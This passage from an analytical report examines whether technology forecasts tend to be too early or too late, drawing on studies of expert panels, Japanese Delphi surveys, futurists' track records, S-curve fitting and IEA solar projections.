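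Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, but suggests that others could score its forecasts with different methods. The spreadsheets attached to the report make that possible.

### Counting the unrealised forecasts

The most serious objection to the "equally likely" conclusion is that 187 forecasts have no measured timing error. Leaving out unrealised forecasts hides the worst of those that were too early, as explained in the previous section, and the effect here could be large. For example, a forecast made in 1967 for the year 2000 would be 33 years too late if the event happened almost at once, but if the event had happened by 2018, the forecast could be at most 18 years too early.

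The analysts excluded forecasts that were too recent to judge, so the dates of the remaining forecasts had passed. To count fairly, they also needed to classify a forecast as too early if its event still hadn't happened, but they didn't.

If all 187 count as too early, then the typical forecast was too early. At least 26 of the 52 realised quantitative-trend forecasts were also too early, because their median error is above zero. Together these make 213 of the 423 forecasts, just over half, before adding any early forecasts from the other methods.

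If the 236 realised forecasts split evenly, as the "equally likely" conclusion implies, 118 were too early and 118 too late. Counting all the unrealised forecasts as too early raises the early share to 72 per cent. Counting half of them gives 64 per cent, and a quarter gives 58 per cent. The realised forecasts may lean towards late, as their average suggests. But even if 60 per cent of them were too late, adding 48 unrealised forecasts, about a quarter of the unrealised total, would put early forecasts in the majority.

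### Why some unrealised forecasts were not too early

Counting all 187 as too early would be a mistake, because some of them could not have come true at a later date. One forecast in the database put economic growth in Latin America at between 5.4 and 7.3 per cent a year from 1980 to 2000. The actual average was 2.3 per cent, and because the period is over, no later year can make the forecast come true. If growth had been within the range, the scoring rules would have given the forecast an error of zero. Zero is therefore the only error, early or late, that forecasts of this kind can add to the data.

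Similarly, if a forecast said that something would stay the same and it had changed by the forecast year, the analysts did not look for a date of realisation. A failed forecast of this kind usually means that the forecaster missed a change, which is close to the opposite of expecting one too soon.

Some technology forecasts were wrong about direction. In 1975, NASA expected that by 2000 a given set of mission objectives would need at least 30 per cent less transmitted data than in 1974. Instead, data volumes grew greatly. The Skylab space station was meant to generate about five gigabytes over its whole mission, while the Terra satellite, launched in 1999, sent back 194 gigabytes a day. Calling NASA's forecast too early would suggest that the decline is still coming.

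Other cases are much clearer. The same NASA document predicted that by 2000 large crews in space could have life-support systems that recycled everything. No such system existed when the analysts checked again in 2018, so the forecast was at least 18 years too early. NASA also expected an Earth-observation satellite to return ten trillion bits of images a day by 2000, but none had done so by 2017.

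A reusable heavy rocket that lands vertically is a borderline case. NASA had forecast one for some time between 1975 and 2000, as part of low-cost transport to orbit. The analysts found that such a rocket existed by 2018 but had not yet shown the low cost, so they counted the forecast as unrealised. A scorer who required only that the rocket fly would have given it a date. The forecast was too early under either definition, and both would have left it out of the average. Under the looser definition, its error would have been about 30 years, measured from the midpoint of 1987.5, and the analysts removed errors above 23 years.

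Some predicted technologies may never arrive. NASA forecast that by 2000 the largest spacecraft antennas for a certain radio frequency would be 180 metres across, but the largest the analysts found for that year was 9.1 metres. That frequency band is attractive partly because it allows smaller antennas, so engineers may never have a reason to build a 180-metre one. The forecast counts as too early because its date passed without the event, but a later date might not have made it correct.

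### A recount limited to two technology sources

The objections about growth rates and populations apply mainly to forecasts based on models and scenarios, which account for 108 of the 187 forecasts without an error. They matter much less for the expert-sourced forecasts, almost all from the 1964 RAND study, and the qualitative-trend forecasts, all from one of the NASA documents. Both groups are largely about technical capabilities. Of their 94 forecasts combined, 44 have a timing error and 50 do not.

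The published figures imply that at most 30 of the 44 forecasts were too late. Among the 19 expert-sourced forecasts, the largest error on the early side was ten years, so at least one was too early and at most 18 were too late. At least one of the 25 NASA forecasts was also too early, and because their median error was zero, at most 12 were too late.

If all 50 forecasts without a recorded error were too early, at least 52 of the 94 forecasts would be early. Early forecasts would outnumber late ones if as few as 29 of the 50 were too early. For the expert-sourced group, 18 of its 39 would be enough, although the experts' forecasts appeared more than six years too late when Mullins averaged only those for events that had happened.

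Vague wording adds uncertainty to this recount, because stricter readings make more of the RAND experts' forecasts count as too early. The experts predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the growth of the internet could satisfy this in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The experts also predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a chess computer might or might not qualify.

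With only two documents, a single cause could also account for many of the errors. Lower spending on space than NASA's forecasters had assumed would have delayed most of what they predicted. Even so, specialists made these forecasts for ten to 36 years ahead, a range in which the dates should be too late according to Amara's law. When unrealised forecasts are counted, the dates in these two documents were more probably too early.

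## Scored predictions of futurists, expert panels and industries

Several smaller studies have scored the forecasts of futurists, expert panels and a technology magazine. The forecasts' success rates range from 3 to 100 per cent, partly because some forecasters were better than others and partly because the graders used different rules. Most of these studies can show that a forecast was too early but have little chance of showing that one was too late.

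### Forecasts with a shared deadline

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that fewer than half had occurred by the end of the century. The graders were a panel of technologists and futurists, according to another abstract of the study, which puts the share that did not occur at more than 55 to 60 per cent. Well over half of a list of very likely innovations should have arrived in time, so Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic. (Their book is also among the documents in the 2018 database, so the two results are not independent.)

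The panel's grades don't show whether forecasts were too late. An innovation that appeared in 1970 counts as a success just as one from 1999 does, because both years fall in the last third of the century. Forecasters can therefore score very well even if they expect everything far too late. Suppose that in 1967 a group lists innovations that will actually take a median of ten years to appear, with about two-thirds taking between five and twenty years. The group expects them all around 2000 and sets that year as the deadline. If the waits are log-normal, about 96 per cent of the innovations will appear in time, even though the group typically expected them 23 years too late.

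When all the forecasts in a list share one deadline, the list can reveal predictions that were too late only if it includes things the forecasters thought would *not* happen by then, or if the grader looks for innovations they left out. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) includes a few predictions that something would not happen in time. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel, a magazine article and a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had fully tested it, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, by 2020, so the grades measure capability rather than wide deployment.

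The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti contrast this with the 14 per cent success rate that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of 11 years or more. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the difference. Fye and colleagues applied the same 30 per cent rule as Mullins, whereas the Army's graders accepted any date up to the deadline and gave partial credit.

Between 15 and 22 of the 81 statements had not come true, depending on whether half-true statements count as successes. Most of these forecasts presumably set too early a date, but the number of failures may be inflated. The grading took place about two years before the deadline, some of the statements originally referred to 2025, and Kott and Perconti had removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made". The five sources also contradicted each other. The novel has an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while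 O'Hanlon expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, so one of them had to be wrong.

O'Hanlon also predicted that networks would lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield. Soldiers now watch live drone video on handheld screens, so that forecast looks too late. The study includes only a handful of such statements, too few to estimate how common late forecasts were. Kott and Perconti acknowledge not counting the technologies that forecasters missed, and call this perhaps the study's most profound limitation.

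They also describe a study with a better design, which treats optimism and pessimism equally. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 scenarios for mental health care and expected nine to occur and nine not to. By 2011, they had been right about 13. Kott and Perconti do not say how many of the five errors were rejected scenarios that had happened.

### Japan's surveys of experts

Japan has surveyed experts on future technology about every five years since 1971 using the Delphi method. The experts fill in a questionnaire estimating when each topic will be realized, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The median year becomes the forecast for that topic, so a grader can look for topics that came true before their forecast year.

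Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, summarised the official assessment of the five surveys published from 1971 to 1992, which covered 4,320 topics. Panels of experts assessed each survey about twenty years later and judged that about 70 per cent of the topics had come true at least in part. They didn't compare forecast years with actual years, because the actual year was often hard to establish, but Yokoo gives a partial measure of how often forecasts were too late. Of the topics that the forecasters had expected to come true only after the assessment, between 20 and 30 per cent had already done so at least in part.

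Calibrated forecasts would produce roughly the same figure as the Japanese survey. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the actual wait falls between half and twice the forecast about two times in three. Then about 36 per cent of the topics forecast to take 23 years would come true within 18 years of a survey, as would about 26 per cent of those forecast to take 28 years. The Japanese result is therefore no evidence that experts generally expected distant events to happen later than they did.

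Life science may be an exception. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to come true after 2010, but the panels found that 29 of them had done so at least in part by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, where many topics also had distant dates, only one or two had. However, Yokoo lists the 13 topics from that survey that came true more than five years early, and the panels had rated all of them as only partially realised. They include an explanation of the neurobiological basis of human emotion and a human-made balance in the Earth's heat budget. It is unclear how people had partly achieved that balance by 2009.

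Cloning is a much clearer case. Experts answering the sixth survey, just before the announcement of the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Their forecast was 18 years too late. Yokoo attributes the error partly to the median, which hides the views of a minority who see a breakthrough coming.

Medicine also provides one of the clearest examples of the opposite error. In surveys from 1977 to 2009, experts kept predicting that a way to prevent the spread of cancer cells was roughly 14 to 21 years away. In 1977 they expected such techniques to arrive in 1993. The 1982 survey gave 1999 or 2003 for a similar topic, depending on the panel, and the 1992 survey gave 2007 and 2011. The 2009 survey put the development of a suitable drug in 2023.

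The Japanese surveys did worst in transport. *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues, 2026) examined 167 transport topics from the surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001. Their university's summary, *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, reports 647 observations, an accuracy of about 25 per cent and the lowest scores in aviation and rail. The observations are not independent, because there are almost four per topic.

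HSE University interprets the result to mean that three out of four forecasts did not come true, but it does not divide the errors into early and late. Many of the forecasts were presumably too early, but some may have described systems that nobody will ever build, and some from 2001 may not yet be due. The result suggests that lateness was not the main problem in transport, but it does not show exactly how many forecasts were too early.

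The researchers also found that accuracy fell from 26.4 per cent in the first round of questions to 23.4 per cent in the second. They suggest that seeing the group's answers encourages conformity. However, if the observations divide evenly between the rounds, the difference is about ten forecasts.

### Counting what forecasters missed

Two studies looked for innovations that the forecasters had failed to mention. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) revisited forecasts from 2001, in which expert panels estimated the chance that various innovations would be in widespread clinical use within twenty years. In 2017 and 2018, new panels that included some of the original experts graded 17 of the forecasts, five on Alzheimer's disease and 12 on heart disease. They rated 15 as close to correct or at least "directionally correct".

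The grading was generous. The panel had given each Alzheimer's innovation a 30 or 40 per cent chance, and none was on course to be in use by 2021. The graders still rated four of the five forecasts close to correct, because the panel had considered the innovations unlikely and research on them continued. The probabilities are more informative than the grades. They add up to 1.8 expected successes, but there were none. If the five outcomes were independent, a calibrated panel would see no successes about 11 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the panel was too optimistic.

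The graders rejected two forecasts about heart disease, both of which were too optimistic. The 2001 panel had been certain that magnetic resonance imaging would replace the usual catheter-based imaging of the heart's arteries. It had also given even odds that pacemakers or defibrillators would be used to control atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But the graders also agreed that the 2001 panels had missed three important innovations: brain scans that reveal the proteins associated with Alzheimer's disease, the replacement of heart valves through a catheter, and a form of pacing that coordinates the heart's contractions. Two overestimates and three omissions do not suggest that the panels consistently expected too much or too little.

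Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The editors had written that their choices would "soon have a profound impact" on the economy and daily life. Funk found global sales figures, mostly for 2015, for 33 of the 40. Only data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage had sales above $10 billion, and 14 technologies had sales below $100 million.

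Funk chose the $10 billion threshold himself, and the magazine's "soon" did not specify a date. Still, a technology with sales below $100 million after ten years or more had not had a profound impact soon. Some of the picks were early rather than wrong. Natural language processing, which the magazine picked in 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion but is now the basis of AI chatbots.

Funk also found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion that the magazine had never chosen. Smartphones led with $400 billion, followed by cloud computing with $175 billion, internet-connected everyday devices (the "internet of things") with $130 billion and tablet computers with $60 billion. These omissions are weaker evidence of lateness than they seem, because editors who pick ten technologies a year are not predicting that everything else will fail, and because Funk searched the business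 press for successes after the fact.

### Why graders disagree

A grader has to decide which outcomes belong to which forecast. Funk credited the magazine's choice of data mining with the sales of "big data" products, but counted cloud computing as a miss even though the magazine had chosen grid computing, an earlier way of sharing distant computers. The magazine had also chosen wireless sensor networks, which overlap with the internet of things. A grader who matched those two pairs would count six hits and six misses, instead of Funk's four hits and eight misses.

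Whether to count partial successes causes even larger disagreements. The Institute for Future Engineering (2011), in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, compared the results of the Japanese surveys about twenty years after each was conducted. The share of topics that had fully come true fell from 28 per cent for the first survey to 10 per cent for the fifth. If partial successes count, the share instead rose slightly, from 64 to 68 per cent.

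The institute later reviewed topics from its 1992, 1997 and 2001 surveys, the same three that the transport study used. About 70 per cent had come true at least in part, according to its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). This result is more striking because the review included 1992 topics only if an earlier review had marked them unrealised. Transport is a difficult field, but the two studies' different treatment of partial success probably explains some of the gap between this figure and the transport study's 25 per cent.

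Graders must also decide whether a forecast is about a particular technology or the purpose it serves. In 1992 the Japanese experts expected an international network using ISDN, a standard for digital telephone lines, to cover almost every country by 2004. The panels marked this as unrealised because another technology had replaced it. A grader who cared only whether people could exchange data between countries might call the forecast correct, since the internet served that purpose. According to Yokoo, alternative technologies had overtaken about 30 per cent of the unrealised topics from the fourth and fifth surveys, so it would be misleading to treat all of these as forecasts whose dates were too early.

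The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has received the most conflicting grades. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reported that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86 per cent. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several well-known futurists, checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and found that 7 per cent were accurate. The two figures may not cover exactly the same predictions. Leniency about dates explains little of the difference, because the higher figure would still be 78 per cent without the 12 near misses. The graders must have disagreed about what the predictions meant or what had happened.

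Luu's main criticism is that Kurzweil rounds facts up to fit a theory of accelerating progress. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu estimates that it was then rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, 15 years after the original prediction, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029. Luu attributes most of Kurzweil's failed predictions to slower growth than expected, which implies that the predictions were mainly too early.

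### Computing, transport, medicine and food

The table sorts the evidence by field. Forecasts that had not come true by their deadline appear as possible evidence of earliness.

| Field | Study | Evidence of forecasts that were too early | Evidence of forecasts that were too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and communication | Albright | About 20 per cent not realised | None possible |
| Eight other fields | Albright | About half or more not realised | None possible |
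| Military information technology | Kott and Perconti | 2 to 6 of 38 not realised | Not counted |
| Weapons, vehicles and protection | Kott and Perconti | 13 to 16 of 43 not realised | Not counted |
| Transport | HSE University | About 75 per cent not realised | Not reported |
| Life science | Yokoo | Not reported | 29 of 46 distant topics at least partly realised |
| Medicine | Shekelle and Goldman | 2 of 17 forecasts rejected | 3 missed innovations |

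Computing has the best record, as it did in the study by Fye and colleagues. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. The 80 per cent success rate is also about right for innovations described as very likely.

When forecasts share a deadline, however, greater accuracy means only that fewer of them were too early. Forecasters who underestimated the growth of computing would have scored just as well, and there are some signs that they did underestimate it. All eight technologies that Funk says the magazine missed depend on computers, phones or the internet, and O'Hanlon's doubts about battlefield imagery concerned networks. This evidence fits the size reading of Amara's law better than the horizon reading, because none of it shows that people predicted dates for these technologies that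 were too late.

HSE University points to different obstacles in transport and energy forecasting: long-lived infrastructure, slow-moving institutions and environmental constraints. Yokoo reports that cost was a major reason forecasts failed in transport, energy, construction and space. These explanations resemble Greenstein's economic frictions, which should affect wider adoption even more than early use. Yet transport forecasts were least accurate for technologies just entering practical use or undergoing their first improvements, and much more accurate for wider adoption. The researchers suggest that the middle stage is hard to forecast because several similar technologies are competing, as battery and hydrogen cars did, and experts have to guess which will succeed commercially.

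In medicine, whether advances came earlier or later than experts forecast seems to depend on the kind of advance. Many of the Japanese life-science topics that came true early were about understanding something or developing a first version of it, and partial progress was enough to count. The forecasts whose dates kept moving later were about treatments that work in patients. A single correction for all medical forecasts would therefore be too crude.

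A study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, collected public predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. As a group, these predictions were too optimistic. Sandberg commented that progress was real but slower than hoped, so the forecasters had misjudged the rate but not necessarily the eventual outcome. Predictions about a young industry are also a poor test of whether long-run forecasts err late, because the more distant dates have yet to pass.

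### Producers and outsiders

Many of the cultured-meat predictions came from companies or from journalists repeating their claims. Companies are rewarded for promising early dates, so one would expect a poor record even if people inside the industry privately hold more cautious views. The study had no comparable forecasts from outsiders, so it can't separate the effect of being a producer from the difficulty of the technology. Company forecasts of self-driving cars have the same problem.

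Surveys make it easier to compare producers with outsiders, because both answer the same questions. Gunther Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) used a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Among respondents who rated their own expertise highly, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government, especially about whether innovations would be realised. Tichy attributes the optimism of top experts to their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate the problems of realising and spreading an innovation.

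Most of the long-range forecasts in those surveys were not yet due in 2002, so the comparison shows which group was more optimistic, not which was more accurate. If the average respondent was too pessimistic, the optimists in business could have been more accurate. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments on the planning fallacy, in which people predicted earlier completion dates for their own work than observers did.

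Shekelle and Goldman found a similar difference between panels and individuals when they looked for articles from 1999 to 2001 about the future of Alzheimer's and heart disease. Most articles were vague, but the few that made firm predictions tended to be more optimistic than the 2001 panels. One well-known Alzheimer's researcher expected that doctors would "shortly" have several drugs to slow the disease, but the panel gave no Alzheimer's innovation even a 50 per cent chance within twenty years. This supports Sandberg's suggestion that published predictions leave out the sceptics.

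Expert knowledge can also improve forecasts. In Luu's grading, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, while Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50 per cent. Luu credits Yegge's success to detailed knowledge of the field. But Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia and then, after they had all done badly, added people remembered for predicting well, so some of the gap comes from how the forecasters were selected.

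The economist Bryan Caplan had the highest score, 100 per cent. He mostly made conservative predictions and bet against claims that seemed foolish. His record shows that rejecting bold claims can be a reliable way to be right, but not how to date inventions that do arrive, because a forecaster can score very well this way without ever predicting when an invention will arrive.

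## Projections of technology costs and adoption

Graders have less room to disagree about what a forecast meant when it predicts a quantity, such as the price of solar panels or the number installed. These forecasts often include a figure for every year, so graders can check whether the errors change direction as the horizon grows. Solar power is the best-documented case, and for decades forecasts of its growth were too low, and therefore too late. Across a wider set of technologies, some forecasts were too early and others too late.

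### Why early data say little about the ceiling

Adoption of a successful technology usually starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the market fills. A standard formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Q(t) is the level of adoption in year t, L is the ceiling it approaches, k sets the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the year when adoption reaches half of L. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential whatever the value of L, so forecasters can estimate the growth rate from early data much better than they can estimate L.

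An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose every household will eventually own a certain product, and the ratio of owners to non-owners doubles every two years. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent. The true shares of owners are 1.00 per cent in 2000, 1.98 in 2002 and 3.88 in 2004, which a statistical office rounds to 1.0, 2.0 and 3.9. If a logistic curve passes through three equally spaced values *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂, its ceiling is:

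L = (1/*y*₀ + 1/*y*₂ − 2/*y*₁) / (1/(*y*₀*y*₂) − 1/*y*₁²)

For the rounded shares this is 0.2564 / 0.00641, or 40 per cent. The fitted curve is close for 2006, giving 7.3 per cent when the true share is 7.5 per cent, but for 2014 it gives 32 per cent when the true share is 56 per cent. The product passes 50 per cent in 2013, but the fitted curve never reaches that level.

If a small error in the other direction had led the office to publish 4.0 for 2004, the shares would have doubled exactly each time and the fitted curve would have had no ceiling. A forecaster who rejects such fits as absurd will be left mostly with fits whose ceilings are too low.

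*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) notes that determining the timescale of a logistic curve requires data from beyond its midpoint. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that a forecast is of little use by then because most of the development has already happened.

### A statistical explanation of Amara's law

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) argued that fitted S-curves systematically underestimate later growth and that this may help explain Amara's law. The evidence comes from simulations rather than historical data. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 series of 50 yearly observations from a logistic curve with a known ceiling, added random noise and fitted a new curve to each series.

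When the series stopped at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 0.4 times the true ceiling, and half of the estimates were between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true ceiling. The forecasts followed the true curve up to about 20 per cent of its ceiling and then fell behind. The bias persisted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the curve. A second common fitting method gave a median of 0.7 times the true ceiling, but a quarter of its estimates were at least 20 times too high. Its median forecast was therefore too low, and its mean forecast was far too high.

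Wagenvoort attributes the bias to the difficulty of telling a low ceiling with fast growth from a high ceiling with slower growth. That explains why the estimates are uncertain, but not why they are usually too low. One of the thesis's checks suggests that the fitting method is partly responsible. When Wagenvoort made the noise proportional to the level of adoption, at about 10 per cent, and fitted the curve to the logarithms of the data, the estimates were approximately unbiased even early on. The noise in the main simulations was also about 10 per cent at low levels of adoption, so the early data must have looked much the same. Wagenvoort had to raise the proportional noise to about 28 per cent to reproduce the underestimate.

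The simulations also give little support to the short-run half of Amara's law. Wagenvoort says the fits slightly overestimate near-term adoption because their growth rates are too high, but the median fitted growth rate was within 1 per cent of the true one.

The proposed remedy is to fit the curve as usual, then simulate many series with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, and measure how far short the fitted ceilings fall at a similar stage. If they average 0.4 times the true ceiling, the forecaster divides the original estimate by 0.4, so an estimate of 40 becomes 100. In Wagenvoort's tests, this brought the median estimate at 5 per cent adoption back to about the true ceiling. But the forecaster has to know what kind of noise the data contain, and the method works less well when the data are very noisy. Wagenvoort estimates that solar data are about five times as noisy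 as the main simulations.

Wagenvoort's remedy, applied to solar data up to 2024, gives a world capacity of 9,035 gigawatts in 2030, which now looks high. The world added just over 600 gigawatts in 2025, bringing capacity to about 2,800, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. Reaching 9,035 by the end of 2030 would take about 1,250 gigawatts a year, twice the 2025 rate. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects only 3,600 gigawatts of additions from 2026 to 2031. Wagenvoort's figure could still prove right if the agency's forecast is as far off as its past ones.

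### Two decades of solar projections

The IEA publishes long-range projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The researcher Auke Hoekstra compared successive editions with actual solar installations in a well-known graph. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the pattern. In its New Policies Scenario, the agency projected that annual installations would stay roughly constant. The next year installations had grown, so the agency raised the starting point but again projected a nearly flat line.

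Such an error grows quickly. If installations rise by 30 per cent a year, a flat projection is 23 per cent too low after one year and 73 per cent too low after five. However, the projection is never too high, even in the short run.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. In a column for pv magazine, they reported that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were much too low. Even in the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, annual solar additions peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, a rate the world nearly reached in 2025. The researchers advocate an energy system based entirely on renewables and expect far more solar power than the IEA does, but their finding that past projections were too low does not depend on their own projections.

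One defence of the IEA is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The New Policies Scenario showed what would follow from particular policies, and governments later adopted stronger ones. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes more generally that many energy projections describe the best path under stated conditions. A scenario that is sound on its own assumptions can still be a poor guide to what will happen.

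This defence does not cover commercial forecasters, who were trying to predict the market. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast that the world would install 124 to 157 gigawatts of solar power in 2021. By the time PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* appeared, the firm had raised its forecast for that year to 160 to 209 gigawatts. The firm acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or significantly below it. These forecasts were for two years ahead, and according to Amara's law, people should expect too much over so short a period.

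In October 2025, however, the IEA cut its forecast for renewable capacity growth from 2025 to 2030 by 5 per cent, mainly because it expected less solar power, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Renewable additions then dipped in 2026, as Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports. The agency's Current Policies Scenario again projects flat solar additions, averaging 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to pv magazine. It is too early to tell whether that projection will be wrong like the earlier ones.

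### Experts against trend lines

Forecasts of solar costs have also been too pessimistic. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways of forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. One was expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs and how likely each is. The other method extended past trends using one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law assumes that they do so each time cumulative production doubles.

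Meng and colleagues made trend forecasts as if from various past years and compared these and expert forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The trend models came closer than the experts, and their ranges included the actual costs more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', even though the experts had done worse in the 2019 comparison.

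Experts may underestimate cost declines partly because they fear ridicule. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in cost within ten years, even though solar power has achieved one. Experts may do better when asked about something they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and researchers convert these ratings into a likely rate of cost decline. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83 and 100 per cent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

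The six technologies are a small sample, and Laura Diaz Anadon, who co-wrote the study, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it covered a particular period and correlated energy technologies. If cheap finance or strong government support lowered the costs of several at once, their forecasts would have missed in the same direction for the same reason.

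### How far a cost forecast should miss

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a simple trend forecast on a much broader set of technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and energy. They also calculated how large the forecast's errors should be at each horizon.

Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*, and later years do not undo the shock. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average yearly change over the past *m* years and continue it from today's cost. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which adds *K*²τ to the variance of the error. It can also go wrong because the estimated trend is inexact. The variance of that estimate is *K*²/*m*, and the mistake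 repeats every year, so it adds *K*²τ²/*m*. The total is:

expected squared error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term is larger until the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back, after which the second is larger. The full version corrects for having to estimate *K* and for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Without the carry-over, the predicted errors would be too small to match the data.

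Farmer and Lafond's data for solar panels cover 33 yearly changes in cost, with an average fall of about 10 per cent and a *K* of 0.15. With the carry-over included, a ten-year forecast has a standard error of about 0.73 on the log scale, or a factor of about two in cost, and costs take about seven years to halve at that rate of decline. A forecaster who predicts from the trend that panels will reach a certain price in ten years should therefore expect to be early or late by around seven years, even if the trend continues.

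The formula gives the size of the errors but assumes that they are not biased in either direction. To test this assumption, Farmer and Lafond went through the past data year by year and made every forecast they could, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no statistically significant bias. At longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, so the forecasts tended to be too early, the reverse of what Amara's law predicts for the long run. However, few technologies had enough data for such long forecasts.

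Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which 13 these would be. If any of them had improved at first and then stalled, dropping them removed forecasts that were too early.

### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. Its costs in the United States rose by a factor of two or three over several decades, while forecasters kept expecting cheap power. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that the forecasters' cost estimates were consistently too low by a factor of about three.

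Forecasts of global nuclear power use could also go badly wrong. In a later chapter written with Farmer, Lafond and Joel Dyer, Wagenvoort developed a method that combines a technology's early data with assumptions based on the growth of many other technologies, and applied it to several energy technologies using only the data available at the time of each forecast.

| Energy source | Data up to | Years ahead | Median forecast |
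|---|---|---|---|
| Solar (generation) | 2010 | 14 | Too low |
| Wind (capacity) | 2010 | 14 | Too high |
| Gas and hydropower (generation) | 30 years before the series ended | 30 | Too low |
| Oil (use) | 1979 | About 40 | Too high, by up to about 20 per cent |
| Nuclear (generation) | 1974 | 50 | Too high, by a factor of more than four |

In 1974 nuclear power was expanding rapidly, and the median forecast of its output in 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours. Actual output was about 2,500 terawatt-hours. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the regulation that followed, slowed its growth. A forecast from 1984, after the first of these accidents, came reasonably close.

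Wagenvoort chose the gas, hydropower, oil and nuclear cases because they were likely to expose weaknesses in the method, so the table does not show how common each error is. It does show that the direction of the error depends on more than the horizon, since solar and wind forecasts made in the same year with the same method missed in opposite directions. The gas and hydropower forecasts were too low because the method assumed a fixed ceiling, while world energy demand kept growing by about 2 per cent a year.

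The same chapter includes a broader test on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 per cent of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two, with almost no overall bias. Two other growth models, the Gompertz and Bass curves, gave forecasts that were much too low on the same data. Fitting S-curves therefore need not lead to underestimates of the long run. However, the more accurate curve had an advantage because the researchers chose its shape after studying the full histories of all 120 technologies. They also acknowledge that the collection favours technologies that succeeded.

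In these results, underestimates are linked more closely to technologies that later grew unusually fast than to long horizons. Solar power forecasts were too low even two years ahead, and the nuclear forecast was far too high fifty years ahead. Hindsight explains only part of the solar record, since the IEA could have seen from its own data that its flat projections kept failing.

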